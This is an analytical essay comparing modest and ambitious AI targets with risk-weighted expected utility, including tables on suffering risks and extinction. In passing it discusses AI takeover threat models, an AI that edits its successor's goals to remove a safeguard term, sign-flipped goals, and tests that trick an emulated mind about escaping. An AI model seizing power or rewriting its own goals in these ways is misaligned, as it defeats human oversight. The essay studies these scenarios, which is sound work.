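If goods and bads are valued separately, a small amount of evil can cancel much of a future's value. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star counts as one unit of good and scores 0.5. A civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars that gets things right everywhere except at one star scores almost 1 for its goods and loses 0.5 for that star, so its total is just under 0.5.

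This fussiness favours the modest target, because a small, clean settlement has few places where things can go wrong. If 1% of it is bad, it still scores about 0.49. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars scores about 0.01 if a hundred of them are bad. Anyone who holds such a view should want an ambitious AI only if it would eliminate almost every evil.

Joint valuation produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. If a million galaxies of misery cancelled out a huge number of happy galaxies, adding a single star system of happy people would turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly-great one. The view may also favour human extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a slight chance of a terrible future could then outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. They conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong, but their example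 of the 0.001% gamble shows that linear views have strange implications too. The conclusion therefore depends on which implications you find harder to accept.

### The running example with a cheaper settlement

If the settlement is worth v instead of 50 and the probabilities stay the same, then with R(p) = pⁿ in Buchak's formula, the modest option scores 0.9ⁿ × v and the ambitious one scores 0.6ⁿ × 100. The modest option scores higher if 1.5ⁿ > 100/v, which means n > ln(100/v) / ln(1.5).

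The third column of the table shows how cautious that is, using Sheila the birdwatcher's even chance of 100 new species or none. The last column fixes n at 2.585, roughly the most caution that Buchak considers reasonable. It shows how high the ambitious option's extinction risk could be before a modest option with a 10% risk became the better choice.

| Worth of the settlement | Modest wins if n exceeds | Species Sheila would accept for certain at that n | Extinction risk at which Ambitious loses its lead, if n = 2.585 |
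|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.55, so even a risk-neutral person picks it | 68 | 17% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 31 | 31% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.04 | 85% |

At Buchak's limit, the settlement has to be worth at least 35 for the modest option to win. If it is worth 10, a cautious person should take the ambitious option even if that option is more likely than not to kill everyone. Even if that settlement carried no extinction risk, n would still have to exceed 4.5 for the modest option to win. On a linear view, the required n becomes absurd. A settlement with one 20-billionth of the possible value wins only if n exceeds about 58, which would make a 90% chance of something count for about 0.2%.

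These figures assume that the ambitious AI has a 60% chance of a near-best future, which is hard to believe if near-best futures are so rare. Fussiness lowers the value of the settlement, but it also lowers the chance of a near-best future, because an AI that gets one factor out of six badly wrong could leave the survivors with a mediocre future too. Suppose the ambitious option still has a 40% risk of extinction, but only a 20% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of one worth 10, the same as the settlement. Its REU with R(p) = p² is 0.36 × 10 + 0.04 × 90 = 7.2, and the modest option scores 8.1. The modest option now wins whenever n exceeds about 1.9, down from 5.7.

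A reader makes a similar point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Moorhouse answered questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps moving into better waters. Since they also doubt that humanity will find the island, he asks why anyone should steer for it rather than for a very good region that is easier to reach. In the running example, his proposal makes sense if that region is worth 35 or more. If all the easily reached regions are worth 1, improving the ship achieves little.

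### Caution counted twice

The thresholds in the table apply only if v measures how good the settlement is, with no allowance for risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by gambles, so on their scale a cautious person's dislike of risk has already raised the value of the settlement.

We can use REU to calculate by how much. Suppose she thinks the settlement is a fraction g as good as a near-best future. She values a gamble with probability p of the near-best future, and extinction otherwise, at pⁿ. She is indifferent between the gamble and the settlement when pⁿ = g, so the settlement's value on the scale is p, the nth root of g. If n is 2, a settlement she believes is worth 25 out of 100 is recorded as 50.

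If she then puts 50 into the REU formula with R(p) = p², the modest option beats the ambitious one by 40.5 to 36. With 25, the value she actually believes in, the modest option scores 20.25 and loses, so counting her caution twice has reversed her decision.

She can avoid the mistake by using either REU with 25 or ordinary expected value with 50. Both favour the ambitious option. The two methods always agree in this example because each option has only one outcome better than extinction, but they may disagree when there are more outcomes, as the Allais lotteries show. If the 50 comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, she should therefore choose the ambitious option however cautious she is.

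Strictly speaking, someone who follows REU shouldn't use Forethought's scale, which applies only to moral views that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. REU violates one of these, an independence condition that works much like the Sure-Thing Principle. An REU follower therefore needs another way to compare futures, which is easy on a linear view because you can count galaxies without thinking about gambles.

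The main evidence for easygoing views often comes from gambles. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi report their intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. For a risk-neutral person, this implies that the utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of any possible future. Someone with an exponent of 2.585 would refuse the gamble even if the utopia had only one 50-millionth of the value, so her refusal is almost no evidence of how good she thinks the utopia is.

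Their paper also contains a better test, which starts with ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. Would you swap them for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience any being could have, and otherwise ten years of no net value? Would you swap them for three days of that experience, with the rest of the ten years neutral? Three days is about 0.1% of ten years, so both swaps offer about the same expected amount of the best experience, but only the first involves risk. MacAskill and Assadi think that keeping the ten good years is better, or not clearly worse, in both cases. If people would keep them even in the second case, risk aversion can't be the reason, and the best possible experiences are probably not a thousand times better than our own best ones. MacAskill and Assadi don't put much weight on this, because we may be unable to imagine experiences we didn't evolve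 to have.

### Do futures cluster at the extremes?

*Beyond Existential Risk* is mainly about whether middling futures are likely. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think making this the sole priority would be justified if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption they call Dichotomy.

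If Dichotomy is true, a settlement must be worth either nearly 100 or nearly nothing. If it is worth nearly 100, everyone should choose the modest option for its better odds of survival. If it is worth nearly nothing, almost everyone should choose the ambitious option.

MacAskill and Assadi reject three arguments for Dichotomy:

- **Any decent civilisation will drift towards the best one.** They imagine an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care, or who avoids moral arguments in case they change his mind.
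- **Value has a low ceiling, so most surviving civilisations end up near it.** Badness seems to have no floor, so bad futures would still spread out over a huge range below zero.
- **The best use of resources is so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it count.** They remain agnostic about this. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, they point out, yet General Motors reliably makes them. What matters is how good the *likely* uses of resources are.

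Their agnosticism weakens part of *No Easy Eutopia*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the best uses of resources would probably be far better than most others. The argument from the number of galaxies doesn't depend on that assumption.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against Dichotomy on the grounds that different groups may divide up the universe. If some use their share as well as possible and others waste theirs, the total can fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum. On a linear view, a settlement that left 35% of the reachable resources to people who used them perfectly would be worth 35 even if the rest came to nothing, which is just enough for Buchak's most cautious reasonable chooser. On the same view, a settlement that kept everyone on Earth forever would be worth almost nothing, however pleasant it was. They add that we should be unsure whether the possible values of the future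 are clustered or spread out, and that averaging a clustered distribution with a spread-out one gives a distribution that isn't clustered.

Without Dichotomy, raising the chance of survival can make the future worse on average. In their example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours creating the government. But if the future would otherwise be worth 100, creating it gains 1 point through survival and loses 5 through quality. In the running example, moving from the ambitious option to the modest one gains 30 points through survival (0.3 × 100) and loses 45 through quality (0.9 × 50).

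### Wonderful at a tiny fraction of the maximum

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that measuring futures against the best feasible one has a "missing mood". A future with a tiny fraction of the maximum value could be vastly better than the world today, with real joy, freedom and discovery, even though that description makes it sound barren.

That doesn't change the arithmetic, since REU depends on how the settlement compares with the near-best future, not on how good life there feels. It matters more to someone choosing for people alive now. Colonizing a billion distant galaxies would hardly improve their lives, so for them a decent world might be worth 80 or 90, in which case the modest option is better even without risk aversion.

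It also matters to a satisficer, someone who wants a good enough outcome and doesn't care how much better it could have been. If the settlement is good enough, she picks the modest option because it has a 90% chance of success and the ambitious one has 60%. Making the ambitious outcome even better won't change her mind. Forethought leaves room for a policy like this, since ranking futures on a linear scale doesn't commit anyone to taking extreme gambles for the best ones. But a 60% chance is hardly extreme, so she would need a broader rule than refusing extreme gambles. The drawback of satisficing is that if the world government's future is also good enough, she will give up 5% of everything forever to remove a 1% risk.

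Moorhouse thinks that some easygoing outlooks are "not totally doomed", such as caring mostly about your own corner of the universe and asking only that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. MacAskill has since put forward a view with a ceiling himself, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate, so the best future contains a wide variety of good experiences rather than endless copies of the single best one. A varied settlement would gain from this, but a hundred billion people might still have only a small part of the range of possible good experiences, so the view isn't clearly easygoing.

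The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to scoring futures at all. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, and that no theorist can calculate the answer beforehand. If so, scores of 50 and 1 are equally meaningless. But the institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, and anyone choosing a target still has to decide whether the difference is worth a greater risk of extinction. Its argument is a reason not to make any settlement permanent while people are still finding out what they value.

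Another objection, raised by a reader in the discussion thread, is that the *Better Futures* series assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and don't consider them unimportant or very unlikely. The product model can't represent such futures, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result.

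Moorhouse and MacAskill do include a negative future in one comparison. A safety-focused option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They score both options on three utilitarian views, setting the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0.

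| View | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone who finds all three views equally plausible might take the average, which favours the safety-focused option by 0.53 to about −333. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. It would mean that when astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, everyone should have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth. Giving the views equal variance makes the options almost equal, while matching the views in pairs where they seem to agree strongly favours the upside-focused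 option.

Even with the simple average, the result depends entirely on the 10% chance of dystopia. If that were a 10% chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would win by 0.70 to 0.53.

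## Which kind of target carries more risk of a suffering-filled future?

In that comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill assigned the entire 10% chance of dystopia to the upside-focused option. One reason to single out an ambitious AI is that a system with full information about what people value also has information about what they would most dread. A modest target may avoid that danger, but it leaves people in control of very powerful machines, and people have a long record of cruelty and neglect.

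### A minus sign in front of human values

Most goals an AI might acquire by accident have nothing to do with suffering. The field's standard example of a pointless goal is making as many paperclips as possible. An AI with that goal would kill everyone to get the materials, but causing suffering would not be its aim. An AI can aim for a future worse than death only if it can tell which futures are that bad.

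In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky turns this observation into a design principle. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AGI's design should be so far from every design with such a risk that no simple mistake could turn one into the other.

Suppose developers write down V, a function that gives every possible future the score humanity would give it. An AI that maximises V can also work out which future scores lowest. If an error puts a minus sign in front of V, the AI will pursue the worst possible future as skilfully as it would have pursued the best. Unless the developers are certain that they have solved alignment, a single error could therefore lead to extreme suffering.

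Extortion could also lead to a suffering-filled future, even without any error. A rival that wants something from the AI can look for the future the AI values least and threaten to create it. If the AI might give in, rivals have a reason to prepare such threats, and they may carry some of them out.

Yudkowsky considers an obvious patch, which is to have the AI maximise V + W instead, where W is a decoy that treats writing a certain meaningless string of characters on paper as the worst possible event. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with slips of paper bearing that string, which is no worse for us than paperclips. Extortionists would likewise threaten to print the string.

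The patch fails because a capable AI can choose its successors' goals. While its sign is still correct, the AI wants to prevent anyone from ever writing the string. It can work out that people would bother to write it only because W makes it so bad. It therefore has a good reason to delete W from its successor's goals, which would remove the decoy and leave V exposed.

A second version of the patch uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe. Deleting W wouldn't prevent the event, so the AI has less reason to delete it. But the developers would have to balance the two terms so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing the event and doesn't neglect everything in V to stop it.

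Yudkowsky prefers that an early task-based AGI not contain a description of which outcomes are terrible. It could avoid terrible side effects by avoiding all large effects on the world that its operators haven't approved. If the sign of its goal were flipped, it might still kill everyone, but it couldn't aim for anything worse because it would lack the information needed to work out what "worse" is.

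Designers can't prevent extinction by staying away from lethal designs. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its limits failed, so every useful design is close to a lethal one. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34, which is very similar in design to one that gets −34. Engineers simply try to prevent the error. He hopes that fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers can stay away from anything close to them as well as trying to prevent errors.

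This counts against ambitious targets such as CEV even if developers never write V down. An AI told to "learn all human values" would also learn what it needs to find the worst future. Arbital's other argument for building a task-based AGI first was that CEV is too difficult, and better engineering might solve that. But better engineering makes this problem worse in one respect, because a more accurate copy of human values would lead to a worse future if its sign were flipped.

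A reader commenting below the entry doubts that an AI could learn what people like without learning as much about what they dislike, because value is mostly relative. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, for example, you have to compare it with not eating one. Yudkowsky's partial answer in the entry is that people who label examples for the AI could put the same "bad" label on death and on everything worse than death. The AI would learn to avoid all of it, but not how to rank it. He admits that a simple mistake might still lead such a system to the true V.

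### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, describes two near misses, in which an AI's goals differ slightly from the intended ones.

In *SignFlip*, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, but someone or something reverses the sign. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can deal with stray cosmic rays, and independent teams can check each other's work for misplaced minus signs. Still, small errors do sometimes produce the opposite of what was intended. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to tell a colleague that a suspicious email was illegitimate but typed "legitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

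In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets happiness slightly wrong and creates vast numbers of abnormal minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each region contains much less suffering than in *SignFlip*, because the suffering is a by-product and not the goal. Tomasik thinks this case is perhaps slightly more realistic, and it would still be terrifying.

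The two cases call for different precautions. An AI that valued happiness and was indifferent to suffering would be fairly safe if the sign of its goal flipped, since it would try to prevent happiness, not create pain. But the same AI might well produce MisconfiguredMinds, because it would want to create as many minds as possible. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering wouldn't fill the universe with minds, but it would be as dangerous as any other if the sign of its goal flipped.

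Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show how even a small chance of SignFlip could matter to someone whose main concern is suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the opposite goal would create the maximum. Giving an AI the goal of opposing suffering therefore increases expected suffering if the chance of SignFlip is more than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern about suffering does harm, but it explains why he is unsure whether anyone should explicitly write that concern into an AI.

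He then argues that the risk of near misses is highest with an intermediate amount of alignment research. With no such research, AI developers wouldn't aim at human values and so couldn't narrowly miss them, while with perfect research they would hit them exactly. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. If humanity is still on the rising side of the curve, a little more progress makes near misses more likely.

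This curve means that developers of an ambitious system can't assume that getting its values nearly right is almost as good as getting them right, and they may not know which side of the peak they are on. Developers of a bounded system that books appointments or designs vaccines don't face this problem in the same way, because the system never needs more than a fragment of what people value.

Sotala and Gloor suggest a less mechanical way for a near miss to happen. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought a half-conscious woman might have improper dreams. They cared about propriety more than pain, though they did care about both. An AI that learned values from such a society, or extrapolated them badly, could put a pointless ideal ahead of relieving agony. It might even learn to admire cruelty, since some people do. CEV's extrapolation should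 prevent this, but nobody yet knows how to specify it.

### Are near misses worse than other failures?

Tomasik isn't sure which kind of target carries more risk. His curve covers only the suffering that near misses cause, and an AI that misses human values completely could also cause a great deal. A near-miss AI that made abnormal minds might still have learned enough about human values to spare them the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would run detailed simulations of animals or people in unbearable pain if that helped it to make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and so create fewer conscious beings than an AI that had learned human values correctly.

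Sotala and Gloor describe two ways in which an indifferent AI could cause suffering. It might build "suffering subroutines", worker robots or software agents that feel pain, because pain guides behaviour efficiently. Evolution produced pain, which suggests it may be the simplest solution. The AI might also create detailed simulations of people to study their psychology, or replay the history of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are. If the simulated creatures are conscious, they may suffer, and the AI may then delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. How common either would be depends on which computations can suffer, which nobody knows. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, as some philosophers think, an AI could run most of its workforce without causing any suffering.

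An AI that kills everyone may then keep working for billions of years, and its universe need not be empty. The 0 in the running example is therefore right only if nothing the AI builds afterwards suffers.

Tomasik still thinks that SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it might decide the question, because they could be so devastating that even a low probability would outweigh everything else, though he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent such futures, gives a more general reason for concern. Most possible goals ignore suffering, so most failures of alignment wouldn't produce an AI that tries to increase it. A training process that almost succeeds makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions, and then a small error in how suffering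 counts can do enormous harm. A bug of this kind once made an OpenAI language model maximise the outputs it was meant to avoid.

All this supports adding some risk of a suffering-filled future to the ambitious option, but it doesn't establish how much. In the running example, we can value such a future at −100, making it as much worse than extinction as a near-best future is better. A classical utilitarian could accept that value if the two futures had equally large populations, while someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would choose a lower number. We can also assume that 5 of the ambitious option's 40 percentage points of extinction risk become a risk of this future instead.

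The worst outcome is now −100, so the calculation of REU starts from there. The ambitious option has a 95% chance of doing at least as well as extinction, which is 100 better, and a 60% chance of a near-best future, which is another 100 better. With R(p) = p²:

REU = −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.6² × 100 = −100 + 90.25 + 36 = 26.25

The modest option still scores 40.5, so its lead has grown from 4.5 points to 14.25. A risk-neutral person would still choose the ambitious option, because for her it has fallen only from 60 to 55 and the modest one is worth 45. She would switch to the modest option if the suffering-filled future were worse than −300.

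### Obedient machines and cruel rulers

The modest option's figure of 40.5 holds only if that option carries no risk of a suffering-filled future. Yudkowsky's principle of leaving fates worse than death out of an AI's goals can't guarantee this, because it protects people from the AI's mistakes but not from what its owner wants it to do. A ruler who wants to torture his enemies already knows what torture is, and he can order the AI to carry it out one approved step at a time.

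Few people want to cause suffering for its own sake, but those who do may be unusually likely to gain power. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research on the "Dark Tetrad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Psychologists have found that these traits tend to occur together, so someone who enjoys hurting people may also be a skilful manipulator who seeks high office. Advanced technology would give such a person new ways to hurt people. Sotala and Gloor imagine rulers who keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, or slaves whose injuries heal so that their owners can hurt them again.

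Cruelty can also come from conviction. David Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, observes that most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders and call for extreme punishment. A fanatic may think it is good to make wrongdoers suffer, and under some ideologies nearly everyone is a wrongdoer. A comment in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who just want to rule. A conqueror has no obvious motive to torment anyone forever, and he might be willing to bargain or change his mind. Whether one person's control of a powerful AI would produce the worst futures therefore depends partly on whether that person is vindictive, fanatical or merely selfish.

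Somebody has to get that control first. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson points out that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception for most of history. He thinks a power grab is a realistic danger if a tiny number of people control hugely powerful AI. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey them, but an AI that carries out whatever its operator approves would not refuse.

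Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks it plausible that a world ruled by one human would be worse than a world ruled by an AI that had seized power for itself. He argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest, so future models may meet those standards better than a randomly chosen person. If he is right, keeping a human in command is less cautious than it appears.

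A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagrees, recalling that people often discussed the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk and that he and others concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. One reason, according to Tomasik, is that human brains are so alike that ordinary instincts would stop most people from wanting as much suffering as physically possible, whereas an AI whose goal had its sign flipped would lack those instincts. He adds, though, that many religious believers have for centuries regarded the eternal torture of most of humanity as just. The politeness of today's AI models is also weak evidence of how an AI would behave after taking over the world, since no model has been in that position and the takeover itself would suggest that something was wrong with the AI.

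Ambitious targets carry these dangers too, since a dictator could try to build an AI that realised his own values instead of everyone's. But a task-based AGI remains open to abuse for as long as it runs, because it takes orders, which a finished CEV system does not.

Developers could reduce this risk by limiting what an AI will do for its operator. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends tighter information security and measures against AI-enabled coups. It also recommends that developers guide the characters of powerful AIs towards wisdom and benevolence, which is in some tension with Yudkowsky's principle. To refuse an order to torture people, an AI has to recognise torture. A crude list of forbidden acts might be enough for that, but a cruel ruler would look for gaps, and closing them all would require something closer to the full account of human values that Yudkowsky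 wanted to keep out.

### A decent settlement with moral blind spots

A modest settlement could be peaceful and democratic and still cause immense suffering to beings whose interests its citizens overlook.

Factory farming is a precedent for vast suffering that few of the people responsible want. People killed at least 10 billion land animals worldwide for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the industry treats many of them badly to produce meat cheaply. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) argue that an AI that faithfully served today's values could preserve and enlarge this kind of neglect. It might run factory farms more efficiently, spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets, or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product of their work.

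Digital minds could make the problem much larger if they are conscious, because developers could copy them cheaply and put them to work in enormous numbers. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, show how ordinary safety work might mistreat such a mind. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company creates in the 2080s from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind barely functions for the equivalent of several million years, and she spends about another million in states that resemble dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently. Her makers then test her in a virtual world. They repeatedly trick her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack people. When she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They regularly erase her memory even when she behaves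 well, in case she is forming a plan.

Every step makes sense as a precaution, but many would be seriously wrong if Emma can suffer. Bradley and Saad don't predict that typical digital minds will have her experiences, and they think it may be possible to align such minds ethically. Their argument also applies to ambitious systems, since developers would test those at least as thoroughly. But under a modest target, a settlement that runs on obedient AI workers would keep producing and correcting them for as long as it lasted, so the mistreatment might never end.

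Sotala and Gloor report an optimistic argument by Ben West that people will stop causing suffering once there are cheaper ways to get what they want. West thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". By this argument, they keep animals in factory farms because it is cheap, and will stop when growing meat from cells is cheaper. Machines reduced the demand for slaves in a similar way. The argument depends on suffering being inefficient, but Bostrom has pointed out that nobody knows whether the most productive digital workers will be happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects that they will be mostly content, but if he is right, profit and wellbeing will coincide only by luck. If they did not coincide, a settlement that nobody tries to perfect would have no remedy.

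Tolerance can be dangerous for similar reasons. One apparently fair settlement would give every living person a planet or a galaxy and let them do as they like with it. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty, since some owners would create victims there. Others might create victims for entertainment. A player of a modern computer game may kill thousands of characters, and the characters in a future game might be conscious.

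A modest target can rule out suffering on a vast scale if it keeps the population small enough, as in the common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live on Earth and never create digital minds. Confining the settlement to the solar system isn't enough, because some published estimates suggest that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them lived in misery, there would be 10¹⁹ miserable lives, a hundred million times the population of the common-sense utopia.

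A settlement can also adopt rules that protect animals and digital minds. The Center for Reducing Suffering proposes bans on some kinds of AI-assisted factory farming and notes that a foundation for such rules already exists. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires policies on technological development to give full regard to the welfare of animals as "sentient beings". But Europe still has factory farms, which shows that people can recognise a duty in law and neglect it in practice.

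An ambitious AI might do better because it wouldn't have to wait for people's views to change. If people would condemn factory farming once they fully understood it, a CEV system should act on that judgement immediately, and if it were powerful enough, it could also stop others from causing suffering elsewhere. But the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that even an AI with thoroughly human values would be safe. Such an AI might be especially likely to spread life through the universe without ensuring that those lives were good. People who love untouched nature might want wild animals on thousands of planets, where they would face hunger, disease and predators.

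### One label for everything bad

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's entry points out another weakness of an AI that gives extinction and worse fates the same "bad" label. If it has to choose between them, it will have no preference. The reader adds that the same AI wouldn't grant death to a severely ill person who was begging for it.

Choices like that could arise in a war between AI systems. Suppose an enemy is about to capture a colony of digital minds and intends to torture them indefinitely. Deleting them first might be merciful, but the AI counts both outcomes as equally bad. It might even put its remaining effort into a plan with a slightly better chance of avoiding both, although the enemy would capture the minds if the plan failed.

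The weakness may not matter much with competent operators, because they know the difference between death and torture and can order the AI to prefer one of them. The danger is greatest when the operators are dead, captured or out of reach, or when events move too quickly for them. A designer has to weigh this danger against the benefit of the single label, which makes an AI less likely to aim at a terrible future but also less useful against an agent that is already aiming at one. That is probably a good trade if other powerful AIs are rare, but it is less clear if there are many of them and some make threats.

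Sotala and Gloor propose a compromise, in which an AI has a demanding main goal and a simpler fallback that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. They think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that merely avoids disastrous suffering than one that realises everything people value. A fallback of "reduce suffering" would be risky, because rival superintelligences could create suffering, or threaten to, to make the AI do what they wanted. The designers would also need tests that people with different values could all accept, and would have to make sure the fallback took over at the right time.

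### How much suffering risk can the modest option carry?

Suppose that cruel rulers and neglected digital minds together give the modest option a 10% risk of a suffering-filled future. It makes sense to take this from its 90% chance of a mediocre settlement, since a stable settlement is what makes lasting mistreatment possible. That leaves an 80% chance of a mediocre settlement, 10% of extinction and 10% of a suffering-filled future:

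REU = −100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.8² × 50 = −100 + 81 + 32 = 13

The ambitious option, with its 5% suffering risk, scores 26.25, so the cautious person should now choose it. The table compares her with a risk-neutral person and with someone about as cautious as Buchak thinks a reasonable person can be.

| Option | n = 1 (risk-neutral) | n = 2 | n = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, no suffering risk | 60 | 36 | 26.7 |
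| Ambitious, 5% suffering risk | 55 | 26.25 | 14.3 |
| Modest, no suffering risk | 45 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Modest, 5% suffering risk | 37.5 | 26.4 | 20.4 |
| Modest, 10% suffering risk | 30 | 13 | 4.2 |

With R(p) = p², the modest option scores the same as the ambitious one when its suffering risk is also about 5%. At Buchak's limit, the modest option scores higher until its suffering risk reaches nearly 7%. Even scores of 13 and 4.2 are better than the 0 for certain extinction.

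Each added percentage point of suffering risk lowers the value of the modest option more, because suffering there replaces a settlement worth 50. In the ambitious option it replaces extinction, so nothing good is lost. If suffering replaced extinction in both options, the modest option with R(p) = p² could carry a suffering risk of about 7.4% before the two were equally good.

Changing the −100 value of the suffering-filled future has little effect on the comparison. At −1,000, both scores would be far below zero, but they would still be equal at a suffering risk of about 5%. This is partly a coincidence of the numbers. With a 5% suffering risk, the modest option has an 85% chance of a settlement worth 50, which counts for 36.1 points, and the ambitious option's 60% chance of 100 counts for 36. Because the good outcomes nearly cancel, the choice depends on which option has the greater risk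 of suffering, however bad the suffering is.

Misjudging that risk does matter more when the suffering-filled future is worse. If that future is valued at −100, a modest option with a 6% suffering risk scores 23.6, 2.6 points behind the ambitious one. At −1,000, it is nearly 20 points behind. Someone who thinks extreme suffering is far worse than extinction should therefore pay less attention to how much the settlement is worth and more to small differences between the two suffering risks.

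Nobody knows how large those differences are, or even which option they favour. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that work on aligning AI with human values doesn't reliably reduce suffering risks. It could keep an indifferent AI from running vast numbers of suffering computations, but it could also lead to more near misses or give malevolent people a tool that obeys them. A bounded system avoids most near misses, but it would also be more obedient to malevolent people.

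The suffering risk of a modest target therefore depends on who can give the orders and whose suffering counts. If several governments had to approve every major task, under laws that protected animals and digital minds, 1% might be a fair guess for that risk. The modest target would then score 37.6 with R(p) = p² and comfortably beat the ambitious option. If a single ruler could command the same system in secret and treat its digital workers as he pleased, 10% might be too low.

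## Can risk aversion rank extinction above both options?

Ambitious and modest goals both aim at survival, but humanity could survive into a future worse than extinction. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might therefore prefer certain extinction to either option. She would not if a suffering-filled future is valued at −100, since even the modest option with a 10% suffering risk scores above 0, the value of extinction. But Pettigrew argues that, with other numbers, a moderately cautious person should prefer to make extinction more likely.

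He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism rather than as advice. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to make humanity's future long and to make it good. At the end of his January 2022 working paper, he says he hopes the argument contains a mistake but admits he can't find it.

### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to secure a long and happy future, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

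Pettigrew considers four possible futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at any time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. In the long miserable future, the same number suffer for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The middling future is either long and mediocre or short and happy. In the last, humanity dies out within a century. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, so the long happy future is worth 10¹⁹. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹.

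He changed several of the numbers in his August 2022 revision, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, and kept the new ones in the version *The Monist* published in 2024.

| Future | Value in the working paper | Chance in the working paper | Value as published | Chance as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
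| Middling | 10¹³ | Nearly 99.9% | 10¹¹ | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

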